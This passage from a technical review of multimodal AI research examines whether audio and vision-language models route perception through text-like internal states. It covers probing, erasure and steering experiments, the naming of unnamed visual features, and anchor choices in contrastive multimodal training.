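| Random | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 | 18.9 / 19.1 | 51.2 / 50.0 |

Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary in both models, but the collapse in scores doesn't support that conclusion on its own. A model that had lost only the transcript could still guess "positive" or "negative" and be right about half the time, so a score of 0 suggests that the models stopped producing valid answers. Billa applied the erasers both while the models processed the audio and while they wrote their answers, and the directions that predict a spoken word may also be needed to write one.

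The random control does not rule this out. In a space of about 4,096 dimensions, 159 random dimensions contain on average less than 4 percent of the variation, while the erased text dimensions may contain much more. Erasing random dimensions also reduced accuracy, by roughly half on emotion and by about 12 points on commonsense questions.

The control that erases pitch and loudness is also puzzling. It removes just two dimensions, yet it lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 15.7 points on sentiment and 19.6 on commonsense questions, where the transcript should be enough. In Qwen2-Audio, the same control also made the transcript harder to read from the hidden states, which shows that sound and text overlap there. Ultravox had almost no such effect, so something else must explain its drop in accuracy.

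Erasing the characters over time disabled Qwen2-Audio but left Ultravox with 63.8 percent on sentiment, while erasing letter counts did more damage to Ultravox than to Qwen2-Audio on news and sentiment. This fits the probe results, which showed text in time order in Qwen2-Audio from the start and very little in Ultravox. An eraser can remove only the information its labels help it find, so a mild effect in one model does not mean that the model depends less on text.

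*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) reports a gentler experiment on Qwen2-Audio. As a control, it removed the five directions in which audio varied much more than text. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the variation in the connector's output, yet the model's prediction error fell by 0.1 percent. Removing five directions in which text also varies eliminated only 1.8 percent of the variation but raised the error by 1.0 percent. The greater harm from losing text-like directions is convincing because the control removed far more variation. The harm was still small, however, and far less than the collapse under LEACE.

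Together, these results suggest that both models probably depend to some extent on text-like states, though in different ways. The closest case to a pipeline with a hidden transcript is Ultravox on news topics. The internal states of Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini were not tested, so there is no basis for extending the claim to speech models in general.

A more selective experiment would erase the text only at the audio positions, then ask the model both what the speaker in a recording said and whether their voice was high or low. If the model could no longer report the words but could still judge the pitch, general damage could not explain the result.

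### Whether newer models use tone of voice

If a model used only an internal transcript, it would give the same answer however a speaker said the words. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* with neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the emotion correctly 34.0 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.9 percent, about twice the 16.9 percent from always choosing the most common emotion, so both models use tone of voice to some extent. When the researchers added the written transcript, Gemini's accuracy rose to 41.7 percent but Qwen2.5-Omni's fell to 19.8 percent, as if it had relied on the neutral words instead of the voice. On laughter, sighs and other sounds without words, no model scored above 22.7 percent.

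Models with similar parts can differ greatly. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, played the same sentences in seven speaking styles to Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which have nearly identical encoders and related language models. They then measured how strongly each model's description of the tone depended on the words and on the style:

share due to words = dependence on words / (dependence on words + dependence on style)

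The share was 97.7 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni. There are many more sentences than styles, which inflates both figures, but the gap between the models remained when the researchers grouped the sentences into seven categories. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised whispering 93.9 percent of the time, and Qwen2-Audio only 1.2 percent. Qwen2-Audio's disagreement with its pipeline on sarcasm is therefore weak evidence that it uses tone.

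Probes alone would have given the wrong ranking of how much the models used tone. Qwen2.5-Omni used tone more than Qwen2-Audio, but the style became less readable through the layers of its language model, declining from 81 to 74 percent, while in Qwen2-Audio it stayed readable at 78 to 80 percent throughout. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's greater use of tone to its training to generate speech, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Chroma-4B also learned to synthesise voices and its share due to words was 84.4 percent.

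*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho et al., 2025) used the logit lens to track such information in three older models. When a model answered correctly, the right word usually became more prominent in deeper layers. When it answered wrongly, the right word often peaked in an intermediate layer and then faded. Emotion emerged in later layers than gender, language or the kind of animal in a recording.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found an extreme case in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Its late hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, but it answered "statement" for every clip. In this and three other models, the researchers then took the average difference between the model's hidden states for two tones and added it to the state just before the answer. The probability of the matching answer rose in all 18 combinations they tested. Qwen2.5-Omni went from recognising 37 percent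 of angry clips to recognising all of them, but strong edits also made it label some neutral clips "angry". As with other steering results, this does not show that the model normally uses the tone.

Spoken words can also override other sounds. In *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026), Step-Audio-2-mini identified the order of two sounds correctly 72.6 percent of the time, but only 7.5 percent when a voice in the recording stated the wrong order. When speech conflicted with the other sounds and pointed to a specific false answer, Qwen3-Omni chose that answer 70.5 percent of the time.

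Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured what 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro gain from the recording itself. They compared accuracy on the original with accuracy on a synthetic voice reading the same transcript. The difference is the recording gain. "Whole recording" tasks ask about things like the speaker or the emotion, and "within recording" tasks ask, for example, which word the speaker stressed:

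| Model | Whole recording: accuracy | Gain | Within recording: accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 33.5% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% | 18.3 | 34.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after extra training | 69.5% | 30.3 | 78.4% | 38.9 |

The open models behave much more like pipelines than Gemini does, especially when the answer depends on how a speaker said one part of a sentence. The last row shows that training can change this without a new architecture. Peng and colleagues trained small additions to ten early layers on about 104,000 questions about sound, and accuracy on questions about the words changed by no more than one point. In the other paper, Billa raised a model's accuracy on emotion from 17.3 to 61.8 percent by training it on emotion, while training on text produced no similar improvement.

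Qwen2.5-Omni already represented most of the information before the extra training. A probe at layer 2 could tell which of two segments had the higher pitch 88.0 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 54.3 percent of the time, close to guessing. The comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and given the start and end of each segment. But after the extra training, the model's accuracy on the probed tasks rose by 27.2 points on average, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 11.0, which suggests that the model mainly learned to use information it already represented. The new skill transferred unevenly to seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, whose formats were absent from the training. Qwen2.5-Omni gained 4.3 points on these tasks, while Gemma-4 12B, trained in the same way, lost 4.1.

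## What is lost when perception depends on words

A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, whereas a transcript contains every word a speaker said. Many visual details have no name. The joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame is as visible as the pedal, but it has no common name. If a vision-language model can use visual information only through words, it should do worse on things without names, even when its hidden states distinguish them.

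Low accuracy on nameless things does not establish this, because the image encoder may have missed the difference in the first place. Researchers therefore compare the model's answers with what a probe can recover from its hidden states:

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the model's best answers

Details that the encoder misses lower both numbers. If the problem is that the model depends on words, the gap between them should be larger for things without names.

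### Points with and without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, ran this comparison on SPair-71k, a collection of photograph pairs with matching points marked on two objects of the same kind. They sorted the points by hand into named points, which lie on well-known parts such as a pedal or a seat, and unnamed points, which lie at places without a common name, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. This gave 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones.

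In one of the unnamed questions, the first photograph shows a silver car with a point marked "REF", and the second shows a blue car with four points labelled A to D. The model has to choose the point that matches REF. The researchers tested such questions in three ways:

- Direct answer: the response already begins with "The correct answer is (", so the model must choose a letter at once.
- Step by step: the model writes out its reasoning first. Qwen3-VL-2B described REF as the top of the rear window, gave both B and D the same description, and chose B. Point B was actually at the bottom of the window.
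- Probe: the researchers take the hidden states for a small square around REF and for one around each option. At each layer, they pick the option whose states are most similar to those of REF. This step needs no words and no training.

On a named question, the same model placed REF on the nose cone of an aircraft. It described the four options as the landing gear, the top of the fuselage, the nose cone and the cockpit windows, and correctly chose the nose cone. The model turned a visual comparison into a search for two matching phrases, which works only if each point can be described with a different phrase.

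The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 25:

| Model and points | Direct | Step by step | Probe, best layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, named | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, unnamed | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, named | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unnamed | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, named | 34.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 |
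| InternVL3.5-8B, unnamed | 28.2 | 34.4 | 51.1 | 16.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B answers almost as well as the probe on named points, but its best accuracy is 17.4 percentage points lower on unnamed ones. The probe's accuracy is also 7.0 percentage points lower there, so part of the model's drop may mean that unnamed points are harder to tell apart. The gap between the model and the probe widens by the remaining 10.4 percentage points.

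The gap was also larger for unnamed points in Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. It was smaller in InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, but their direct answers were close to chance even on named points, so they had little ability that names could improve.

### Invented shapes and unfamiliar faces

Photographs vary in lighting, size and how much of an object is hidden, so Shahgir and colleagues repeated the test with simpler material. They compared ten common shapes, such as stars and circles, with randomly generated squiggles. They also compared the faces of celebrities that each model could identify with AI-generated faces of people who do not exist. An image generator produced four new pictures of every person, real or invented, so that its quirks would affect both groups equally. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models could not use gender or ethnicity as a shortcut.

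| Model and items | Direct | Step by step | Probe, best layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, known faces | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, unknown faces | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 | 29.7 |
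| Qwen3-VL-8B, known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The contrast is greatest for shapes. Qwen3-VL-2B does barely better than chance on squiggles, while the probe is right 74.2 percent of the time. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points. In one response, Qwen3-VL-2B described the marked squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, attributed the same top to option B, and incorrectly chose B. A vague description can fit several squiggles, and the model then picks one of them.

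The face results are weaker. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap is nearly the same for known and unknown faces. Written reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 17.9 points on the faces it could identify, so a missing name cannot be the only reason written reasoning hurts performance.

The logit lens gave results in line with the naming account. At a position on a star, Gemma-3-12B moved from "triangle" and "pointed" to "star" in successive layers, while a position on a squiggle gave "legs". To compare many shapes, the researchers collected the top word at every position of each shape and calculated how little two shapes' sets of words overlapped:

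word distance = 1 − (words in both sets / words in either set)

If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "polygon" and another gives "circle", "round" and "polygon", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.8. In both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, common shapes were consistently farther apart from each other than squiggles were from layer 4 onward.

In a test on paintings, Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning step by step, matched 73.0 percent of paintings by style when it could identify the artists and 37.2 percent when it could not. The accuracy of the same kind of probe also fell, from 68.2 to 51.2 percent. Much of the style information in the unfamiliar paintings may therefore be missing from the model's internal states or out of this probe's reach, so the model's lower accuracy is not enough to show that it sees the style but cannot express it.

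### Teaching arbitrary names

If a missing name causes the failure, supplying one should help, even if the name is meaningless. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B names for ten squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes and questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised matching shapes between two images. The table shows their direct accuracy on the matching task afterwards:

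| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "Mary" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Object names, such as "anchor" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Learning any of the sets of names improved Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy. After it learned object names, its reasoning described both REF and D as a stack of bricks, so it answered D. Accuracy and the word distances between squiggles both increased most with object names and least with random strings.

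The names may not explain all of the improvement. The probe also became more accurate after this training, so the models had learned to represent the squiggles more distinctly as well as to name them. To test this, a control group could train on the same pictures with questions that require telling the squiggles apart but never name them. The ranking of the name sets also differs between the models. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens in a name may matter, but Gemma-3-4B did best with random strings, which were the longest.

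### Training on the comparison itself

The other training experiment taught no names. The same two models practised the matching task on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles of medium complexity, and then had to match shapes they had never seen. The table shows the direct accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Test shapes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New squiggles, same complexity | 28.8% | 98.7% |
| New squiggles, highest complexity | 28.7% | 61.4% |
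| Small mazes | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| Largest mazes | 24.0% | 62.8% |

The mazes consist of straight lines on a grid and look nothing like squiggles. A model that had only memorised a label for each training shape would have had no label for a maze. Training on the task also gave higher accuracy than teaching object names (98.7 against 86.0 percent), while the word distances between shapes were smaller. The models had therefore found a way to match shapes that left less trace of words.

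At least for this task, then, routing through language is learned rather than necessary, since 1,000 examples were enough to teach a comparison that the original training had not, with no change to the architecture. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to the usual combination of pretraining and instruction tuning. Most of that data rewards a model for producing the right words, which usually requires only naming an object, so the training does little to encourage direct visual comparison. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the original training.

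The new skill transferred only partly to photographs. Accuracy rose from 32.4 to 38.1 percent on unnamed points and from 36.6 to 52.3 percent on named ones. If the training had mainly taught the model to compare details without words, accuracy should have risen at least as much on unnamed points as on named ones. Faces did follow that pattern, with accuracy rising 19.3 percentage points for unknown faces and 12.7 for known ones. The model also improved at describing the differences between two computer-generated scenes, and its average score rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10.

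Neither training experiment removed word-like states from a model, so both are indirect evidence about whether the model depends on them. They show that names are enough to solve the task and that a retrained model can solve it without names, but they don't show what the original model does with the words it forms.

### Do missing names explain the gap?

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, argues that the probe had an unfair advantage because it compared the exact squares that people had marked, while the model has to find them itself. Matching squiggles are also pixel-for-pixel copies, so comparing the marked squares can succeed without any sophisticated representation. In Zhang's version of the task, such a comparison was near-perfect at the output of the image encoder, before the language model had processed the image.

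Zhang therefore trained a probe on the hidden state at the answer position, the one from which the model chooses its letter. The model's own scores also received a correction for any general preference for some letters over others. On squiggles, the marked-region comparison, the new probe and the uncorrected model gave very different pictures:

| Model | Marked regions | Probe at the answer position | Model's answers |
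|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 64% | 41% |

For the smaller model, most of the apparent hidden knowledge disappears when the probe uses the same state as the answer. The larger model still has a substantial gap between probe and model accuracy, but names do not seem to explain it. After the correction, the gap was 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for common shapes. Names raised the model's and the probe's accuracy by similar amounts.

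The evidence from Qwen3-VL-2B is less clear. Its corrected gap was 6.0 points for squiggles and −0.2 for common shapes, which leans towards the naming account, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. Prompt format also affects the results. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7 percent of common shapes in the earlier study, which left no gap to explain, but only 63 percent in one of Zhang's tests.

Separate tests measured how well Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape and how well it could find the letter next to a shape with a given name. Based on those results, the model should have scored about 82 percent if it always matched shapes by name. Its actual score was lower, so it was evidently not using names as well as it could, even when they were available.

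Zhang found a different problem on the photographs from SPair-71k. The information about which points match was present at the image positions but did not reach the position where the model answers. The probe at the answer position was no more accurate than the model (43.3 against 43.8 percent), while a readout from the image regions was 16.3 points more accurate than that probe.

Some attention heads let positions in the second image draw on the first, so they can carry a comparison between the two. Zhang identified 32 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Training only the weights that decide what these heads attend to, about 0.02 percent of the model, raised accuracy on the photographs from 43.0 to 71.2 percent after 2,000 examples. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers reached 67.7 percent, so the choice of heads mattered much less than the training. This supports the idea of a learned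 habit without relying on names. The models already hold much of the visual information, and modest training teaches them to compare it.

### Letting the model write down what it perceives

A model that uses text more readily than other inputs may benefit from describing the other inputs in words before it answers. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, tested this on omni-modal models, which process text, images and sound. The model writes a description of what it perceives, then answers with access to both the description and the original input. The method needs no extra training or second model.

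On OmniBench, whose questions require combining a picture with a sound, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.29 percentage points across seven models:

| Model | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 21.4% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 27.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 43.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| OmniVinci | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 39.1% | 42.0% |
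| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The strongest model gained the least. Gemma-4-E2B started below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so part of its gain may come from answering in a usable format.

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, nearly all of the benefit came on questions about speech, where accuracy rose by 12.9 points, compared with 1.8 on music and 0.7 on other sounds. The prompt asked for a word-for-word transcript, so the model acted as its own speech recogniser, but it could still use the recording for the tone of voice that a transcript loses. Extra thinking time does not explain the gain, since giving the model a chance to correct its first answer raised its overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

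Descriptions also lose information and can mislead. In a separate comparison, the Qwen2.5-Omni models averaged 45.2 percent with no description:

| Change to the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add the model's description of the sound | 45.7% |
| Add the model's description of the picture | 40.2% |
| Replace both inputs with the model's descriptions | 34.3% |
| Add a correct description of the sound | 53.1% |

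In this test, the models described the sound in a separate step, without seeing the question, and their descriptions hardly helped. Much of the benefit in the main test may therefore come from knowing what to listen for. The models did well with correct descriptions, which suggests that they also miss or mishear part of the sound, a failure of perception rather than expression.

An and colleagues describe the models as knowing information that they cannot say, but their measure of knowledge is lenient. They count a model as knowing the content of an input if its description mentions at least one of the key elements, while the question may require several. The gap between describing and answering is therefore partly due to the description test being easier.

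### The same content as sound and as image

Omni-modal models often answer the same question differently depending on whether the evidence is a sound or an image, which should not happen if all modalities led to the same internal words. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three such models the same multiple-choice questions with either a sound or an image as the evidence. The models answered the two versions differently in 23 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task.

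Their analysis separates two sets of directions in the hidden state at the answer position:

1. They train a linear classifier to predict the letter that the model itself chooses. Only the differences between the four letters' scores matter, so three directions are enough. These form the answer subspace.
2. They remove the answer subspace from the states for the sound and the image, and train another classifier on what remains. It predicts whether the two answers will differ.

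The disagreement classifier was right 66 to 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and two directions captured most of what it used. An investigator might conclude that these directions cause the disagreement. To test this, Cho and Park shifted the hidden states along them and counted how often the answer changed. They did the same along the answer directions and along random ones. At the largest shift, the results were:

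| Directions shifted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Answer | 83–100% |
| Disagreement | 0–5% |
| Random | 0.5–9% |

The directions that predict disagreement had no more effect than random ones. In a follow-up on one model, the classifier always labeled the shifted state as a disagreement, but the model's answer never changed.

Cho and Park then took questions on which the sound and the image had led to the same answer. Shifting the answer directions for only one modality made the two answers disagree in 77 to 100 percent of cases. Applying the same shift to both made them disagree in only 5 to 25 percent, because the answers usually changed together.

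The comparison between the directions is less even than it looks in the table. Cho and Park measured each shift in units of the normal spread along its own directions. In one condition with Qwen2.5-Omni, that spread was 7.24 for the answer directions and 0.84 for the disagreement directions, so the same number of units made a shift almost nine times as long along the answer directions. At 40 units each, shifts along the answer directions changed 98 percent of the answers and shifts along the disagreement directions changed 1.5 percent. Comparing shifts of similar length is fairer, and the difference is then much smaller. A shift of 5 units along the answer directions (a length of about 36) changed 9.0 percent of the answers, compared with 1.5 percent for 40 units along the disagreement directions (about 34).

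A shift of 40 units is also far larger than any in normal use. At 5 units or fewer, shifting one modality caused less disagreement than shifting both. The answer directions come from the model's own choices, so it is not very surprising that an answer moved along them no longer matches the other. The experiment shows where a disagreement can arise, but not what makes the two answers differ in ordinary use.

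The disagreement directions may only track how hard a question is, as Cho and Park acknowledge. Suppose a model's hidden states encode how noisy a recording is. Noisy recordings lead to more mistakes, so a classifier could use this information to predict disagreement. Changing the encoded noise level would not make a clear recording noisy, and the answer would stay the same.

### From decodable to used

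Whether a probe can decode information from a model's hidden states can be a poor guide to whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered little about the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, yet patching those states changed the answer. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the states at the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

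Probes are also a poor guide to the layers where information affects a model's output. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that swapping states between images affected vision-language models' answers at only some layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B. A probe could use the direction that separates images from text at every layer from 0 to 15, but intervening on that direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

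A probe trained on labelled examples can also learn to combine facts that the model never combines. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes were better at identifying the parts of a correct solution than at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not conclude from this that the model had already solved the problem internally.

The squiggle experiment in *Seen but Unsaid* includes a test of whether the model uses the information that a probe can read at the answer position. Zhang removed or amplified the directions from which the probe read the right answer, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. This suggests that the model does not use those directions to answer. However, a control that pushed the same state directly towards another letter succeeded on only 2.8 percent of squiggle questions in Qwen3-VL-8B. Because even a direct push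 rarely worked, the small change in accuracy is weaker evidence that the model ignores those directions.

Anyone who finds a gap between probe and answer can narrow down its cause by testing several places:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No probe finds the information at the image positions | The encoder or connector lost it, or the probes are too weak |
| Probes find it at the image positions but not at the answer position | The model did not compare it or pass it on |
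| A probe finds it at the answer position, but changing it has no effect | The model does not answer from these directions, if a control edit of the same size does change answers |
| Changing it at the answer position changes the answer | The model can use it, but may give it too little weight |

Zhang edited the answer position for squiggles but not for common shapes, so we don't know whether a name makes the model more likely to use a comparison it has already made. To find out, researchers would have to run the whole sequence separately for things with names and things without them.

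## Choosing the modality that others are trained to match

Training one system to handle text, images, sound, depth maps and motion readings requires examples that connect these modalities. Five modalities form ten pairs, and large datasets exist for only a few of them. Depth maps matched with sounds, for example, are rare. A common solution is to choose one modality as an anchor and train the other four to match it. This requires data for only four pairs, and builders hope the other six will align without direct training.

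Using language as the anchor that other modalities are trained to match needs its own evidence, even though the evidence for a semantic hub seems to make it the obvious choice. Researchers find a hub in a model that has already been trained, whereas choosing an anchor means deciding what training rewards.

### Contrastive training against an anchor

Most anchored systems have a separate encoder for each modality, which turns a whole input into a single vector of length 1. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching inputs together and pushes those of non-matching inputs apart. The standard loss, InfoNCE, works on a batch of pairs:

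loss for input i = −log [ exp(m_i · a_i / τ) / sum over all j of exp(m_i · a_j / τ) ]

Here m_i is the vector of the input, a_i is the vector of its partner in the anchor modality, and a_j stands for each anchor vector in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that concentrates the loss on the wrong partners closest to the input. The fraction is a softmax, so it can be read as the probability of picking the right partner.

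In an invented batch of three pairs, photographs are the anchor, sounds are the other modality, and τ is 0.1. The middle columns give the cosine similarities:

| Sound | Dog photo | Cat photo | Train photo | Probability of the right photo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Meow | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 27% | 1.32 |
| Train horn | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 98% | 0.02 |

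The average loss is 0.46, and nearly all of it comes from the meow, so the next update will mostly move the meow towards the cat photo and away from the dog photo. Builders usually add the same loss in the other direction, where the task is to pick out the sound that matches each photo.

This loss doesn't compare sounds with text. As *RE-TRIANGLE* (2026) points out, anchoring constrains the relationship between two non-anchor modalities only indirectly. Suppose the embeddings of a sound and a caption each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that of the same photo, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The sound and caption embeddings could be identical, or they could lie on opposite sides of the photo embedding, about 74 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.28.

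### Images or language as the anchor

In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) trained other modalities to match images because many sensors naturally record alongside a camera. They paired images or video with text, sound, depth, thermal images and motion readings, and used no pairs without an image or video. The model could still match sounds with text. On ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of sound, it picked the correct written label for 66.9 percent of recordings, close to the 68.6 percent of a system trained on sounds paired with text. From motion readings, it picked the correct activity out of 108 in 25.0 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent by guessing.

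Language still played a large part in these results, because ImageBind's frozen image encoder came from OpenCLIP, which had learned from billions of images paired with text. The anchor was therefore an image space already aligned with language.

In *LanguageBind*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made text the anchor. They froze OpenCLIP's text encoder and trained encoders for video, sound, depth and infrared images to match it. They chose text because language is rich in meaning and well studied, and because most applications compare other modalities with text. Captioned depth and infrared images were scarce, so they used other models to generate both kinds of image from ordinary video frames and to write many of the captions.

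The table compares the two systems, using Zhu and colleagues' figures. For naming tasks it gives accuracy, and for finding tasks the share of queries for which the right item came first, both in percent:

| Task | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| Naming sounds | 66.9 | 91.8 |
| Naming scenes in depth maps | 54.0 | 65.1 |
| Recognising people in infrared images | 63.4 | 87.2 |
| Finding a sound from text (AudioCaps) | 9.3 | 12.2 |
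| Finding a sound from an image (AVE) | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Finding a sound from an image (VGGSound) | 28.7 | 10.0 |

LanguageBind outperforms ImageBind whenever text is involved and does much worse when it isn't. ImageBind was trained directly on video with sound, while LanguageBind could connect images and sounds only through their text descriptions. Each model is better at the pairs of modalities it was trained on, which is a useful rule but little evidence about whether images or language make a better anchor in general.

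The models compared also differ in more than their anchor. LanguageBind's infrared encoder started from OpenCLIP's image encoder, and OpenCLIP alone scored 82.2 percent on the infrared test by treating the pictures as ordinary photographs. So at most 5 points of LanguageBind's 23.8-point infrared lead came from training against text. The evidence that this training helped is stronger for depth, where OpenCLIP alone scored 45.4 percent and training added almost 20 points.

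### A computed centre

Jeong, Namgung and colleagues (2024), in *Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations*, argue that any fixed anchor has three faults. The learned representations depend too much on how informative the anchor is, training does not reward the other encoders for keeping information that only their own modality contains, and nothing trains the non-anchor modalities to match one another.

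Their method, CentroBind, replaces the fixed anchor with an average. For each training example, it slightly alters every available input, encodes the altered versions and takes the mean:

anchor for example j = (vector from modality 1 + … + vector from modality M) / M

The InfoNCE loss then trains each encoder to match this mean. Because the mean includes the encoder's own modality, training also encourages the encoder to keep information that the other modalities lack. If an example has no sound, the method averages the remaining modalities.

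The cleanest evidence comes from artificial data with four modalities that carried different amounts of information about a hidden category. Anchoring on the least informative modality made the category harder to identify from the most informative one than it was with no alignment. CentroBind did better than every fixed anchor.

On real data the picture is more mixed. Jeong and colleagues used 690 video clips from a collection for detecting sarcasm, and compared CentroBind with a version anchored on text. The table shows how often the right item came first:

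| Query and target | Text anchor | Computed centre |
|---|---|---|
| Video to text | 0.446 | 0.483 |
| Sound to text | 0.077 | 0.233 |
| Text to video | 0.812 | 0.591 |
| Text to sound | 0.201 | 0.290 |
| Video to sound | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Sound to video | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Video and sound together to text | 0.309 | 0.745 |

The computed centre made almost no difference between video and sound, where it should have helped most if the main problem with a text anchor were the missing link between non-anchor modalities. The largest gain, in the last row, came on a test that averages the vectors of the two inputs, and CentroBind had trained its encoders to match such averages. CentroBind also trains all its encoders, while the text-anchored method keeps its text encoder frozen, so some of the gains may come from the extra training.

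A plain mean gives a noisy modality as much weight as a clear one. Jeong and colleagues mention weighted averages as an option. *Binding Multiple Modalities via Multimodal Wasserstein Barycenter* (2026) optimises a more elaborate kind of average across all modalities, partly to handle missing ones.

### Measuring all modalities at once

Cosine similarity compares two vectors. Cicchetti, Grassucci and colleagues (2024), in *Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment*, introduced GRAM, which scores any number of vectors together. Three vectors that start from the same point form the edges of a slanted box, and the box gets thinner as they come together. GRAM puts the dot products of all the vectors into a table G, the Gram matrix, and computes the volume from its determinant:

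volume = √(det G)

For three vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine similarities p, q and r, this becomes:

volume = √(1 + 2pqr − p² − q² − r²)

If all three similarities are 0.8, the volume is √0.104, or about 0.32. The loss is InfoNCE with the negative volume in place of cosine similarity, so training shrinks the volume for matching inputs and enlarges it for non-matching ones.

A small volume does not guarantee that all the vectors are close together. In the earlier example, a sound and a caption lay on opposite sides of a photo. Each had a similarity of 0.8 to the photo, but their similarity to each other was only 0.28. The three vectors lie in one plane, so their volume is 0, which is a better score than three vectors that are all close together would get. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes more generally that the volume reaches zero as soon as the box collapses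 in one direction, after which GRAM has nothing left to optimise.

GRAM also uses an anchor. Its loss creates non-matching examples by combining the anchor of one example with the other modalities of another, and Cicchetti and colleagues write that the choice of anchor "plays a crucial role" in the results. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* proposes PMRL, which uses no anchor and instead pushes all the vectors of an example towards a single shared direction.

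Cicchetti and colleagues started from VAST, an existing model for video, sound, subtitles and text, and trained it further on 150,000 clips with the new loss. On MSR-VTT, a standard collection of captioned videos, the retrained model used pictures and sound to find the right video from a caption 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.3 percent for the original VAST. Some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than the new loss. Accuracy rose slightly with more modalities, from 52.8 percent with pictures alone to 55.3 percent with sound, subtitles and depth maps added.

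### What head-to-head comparisons show

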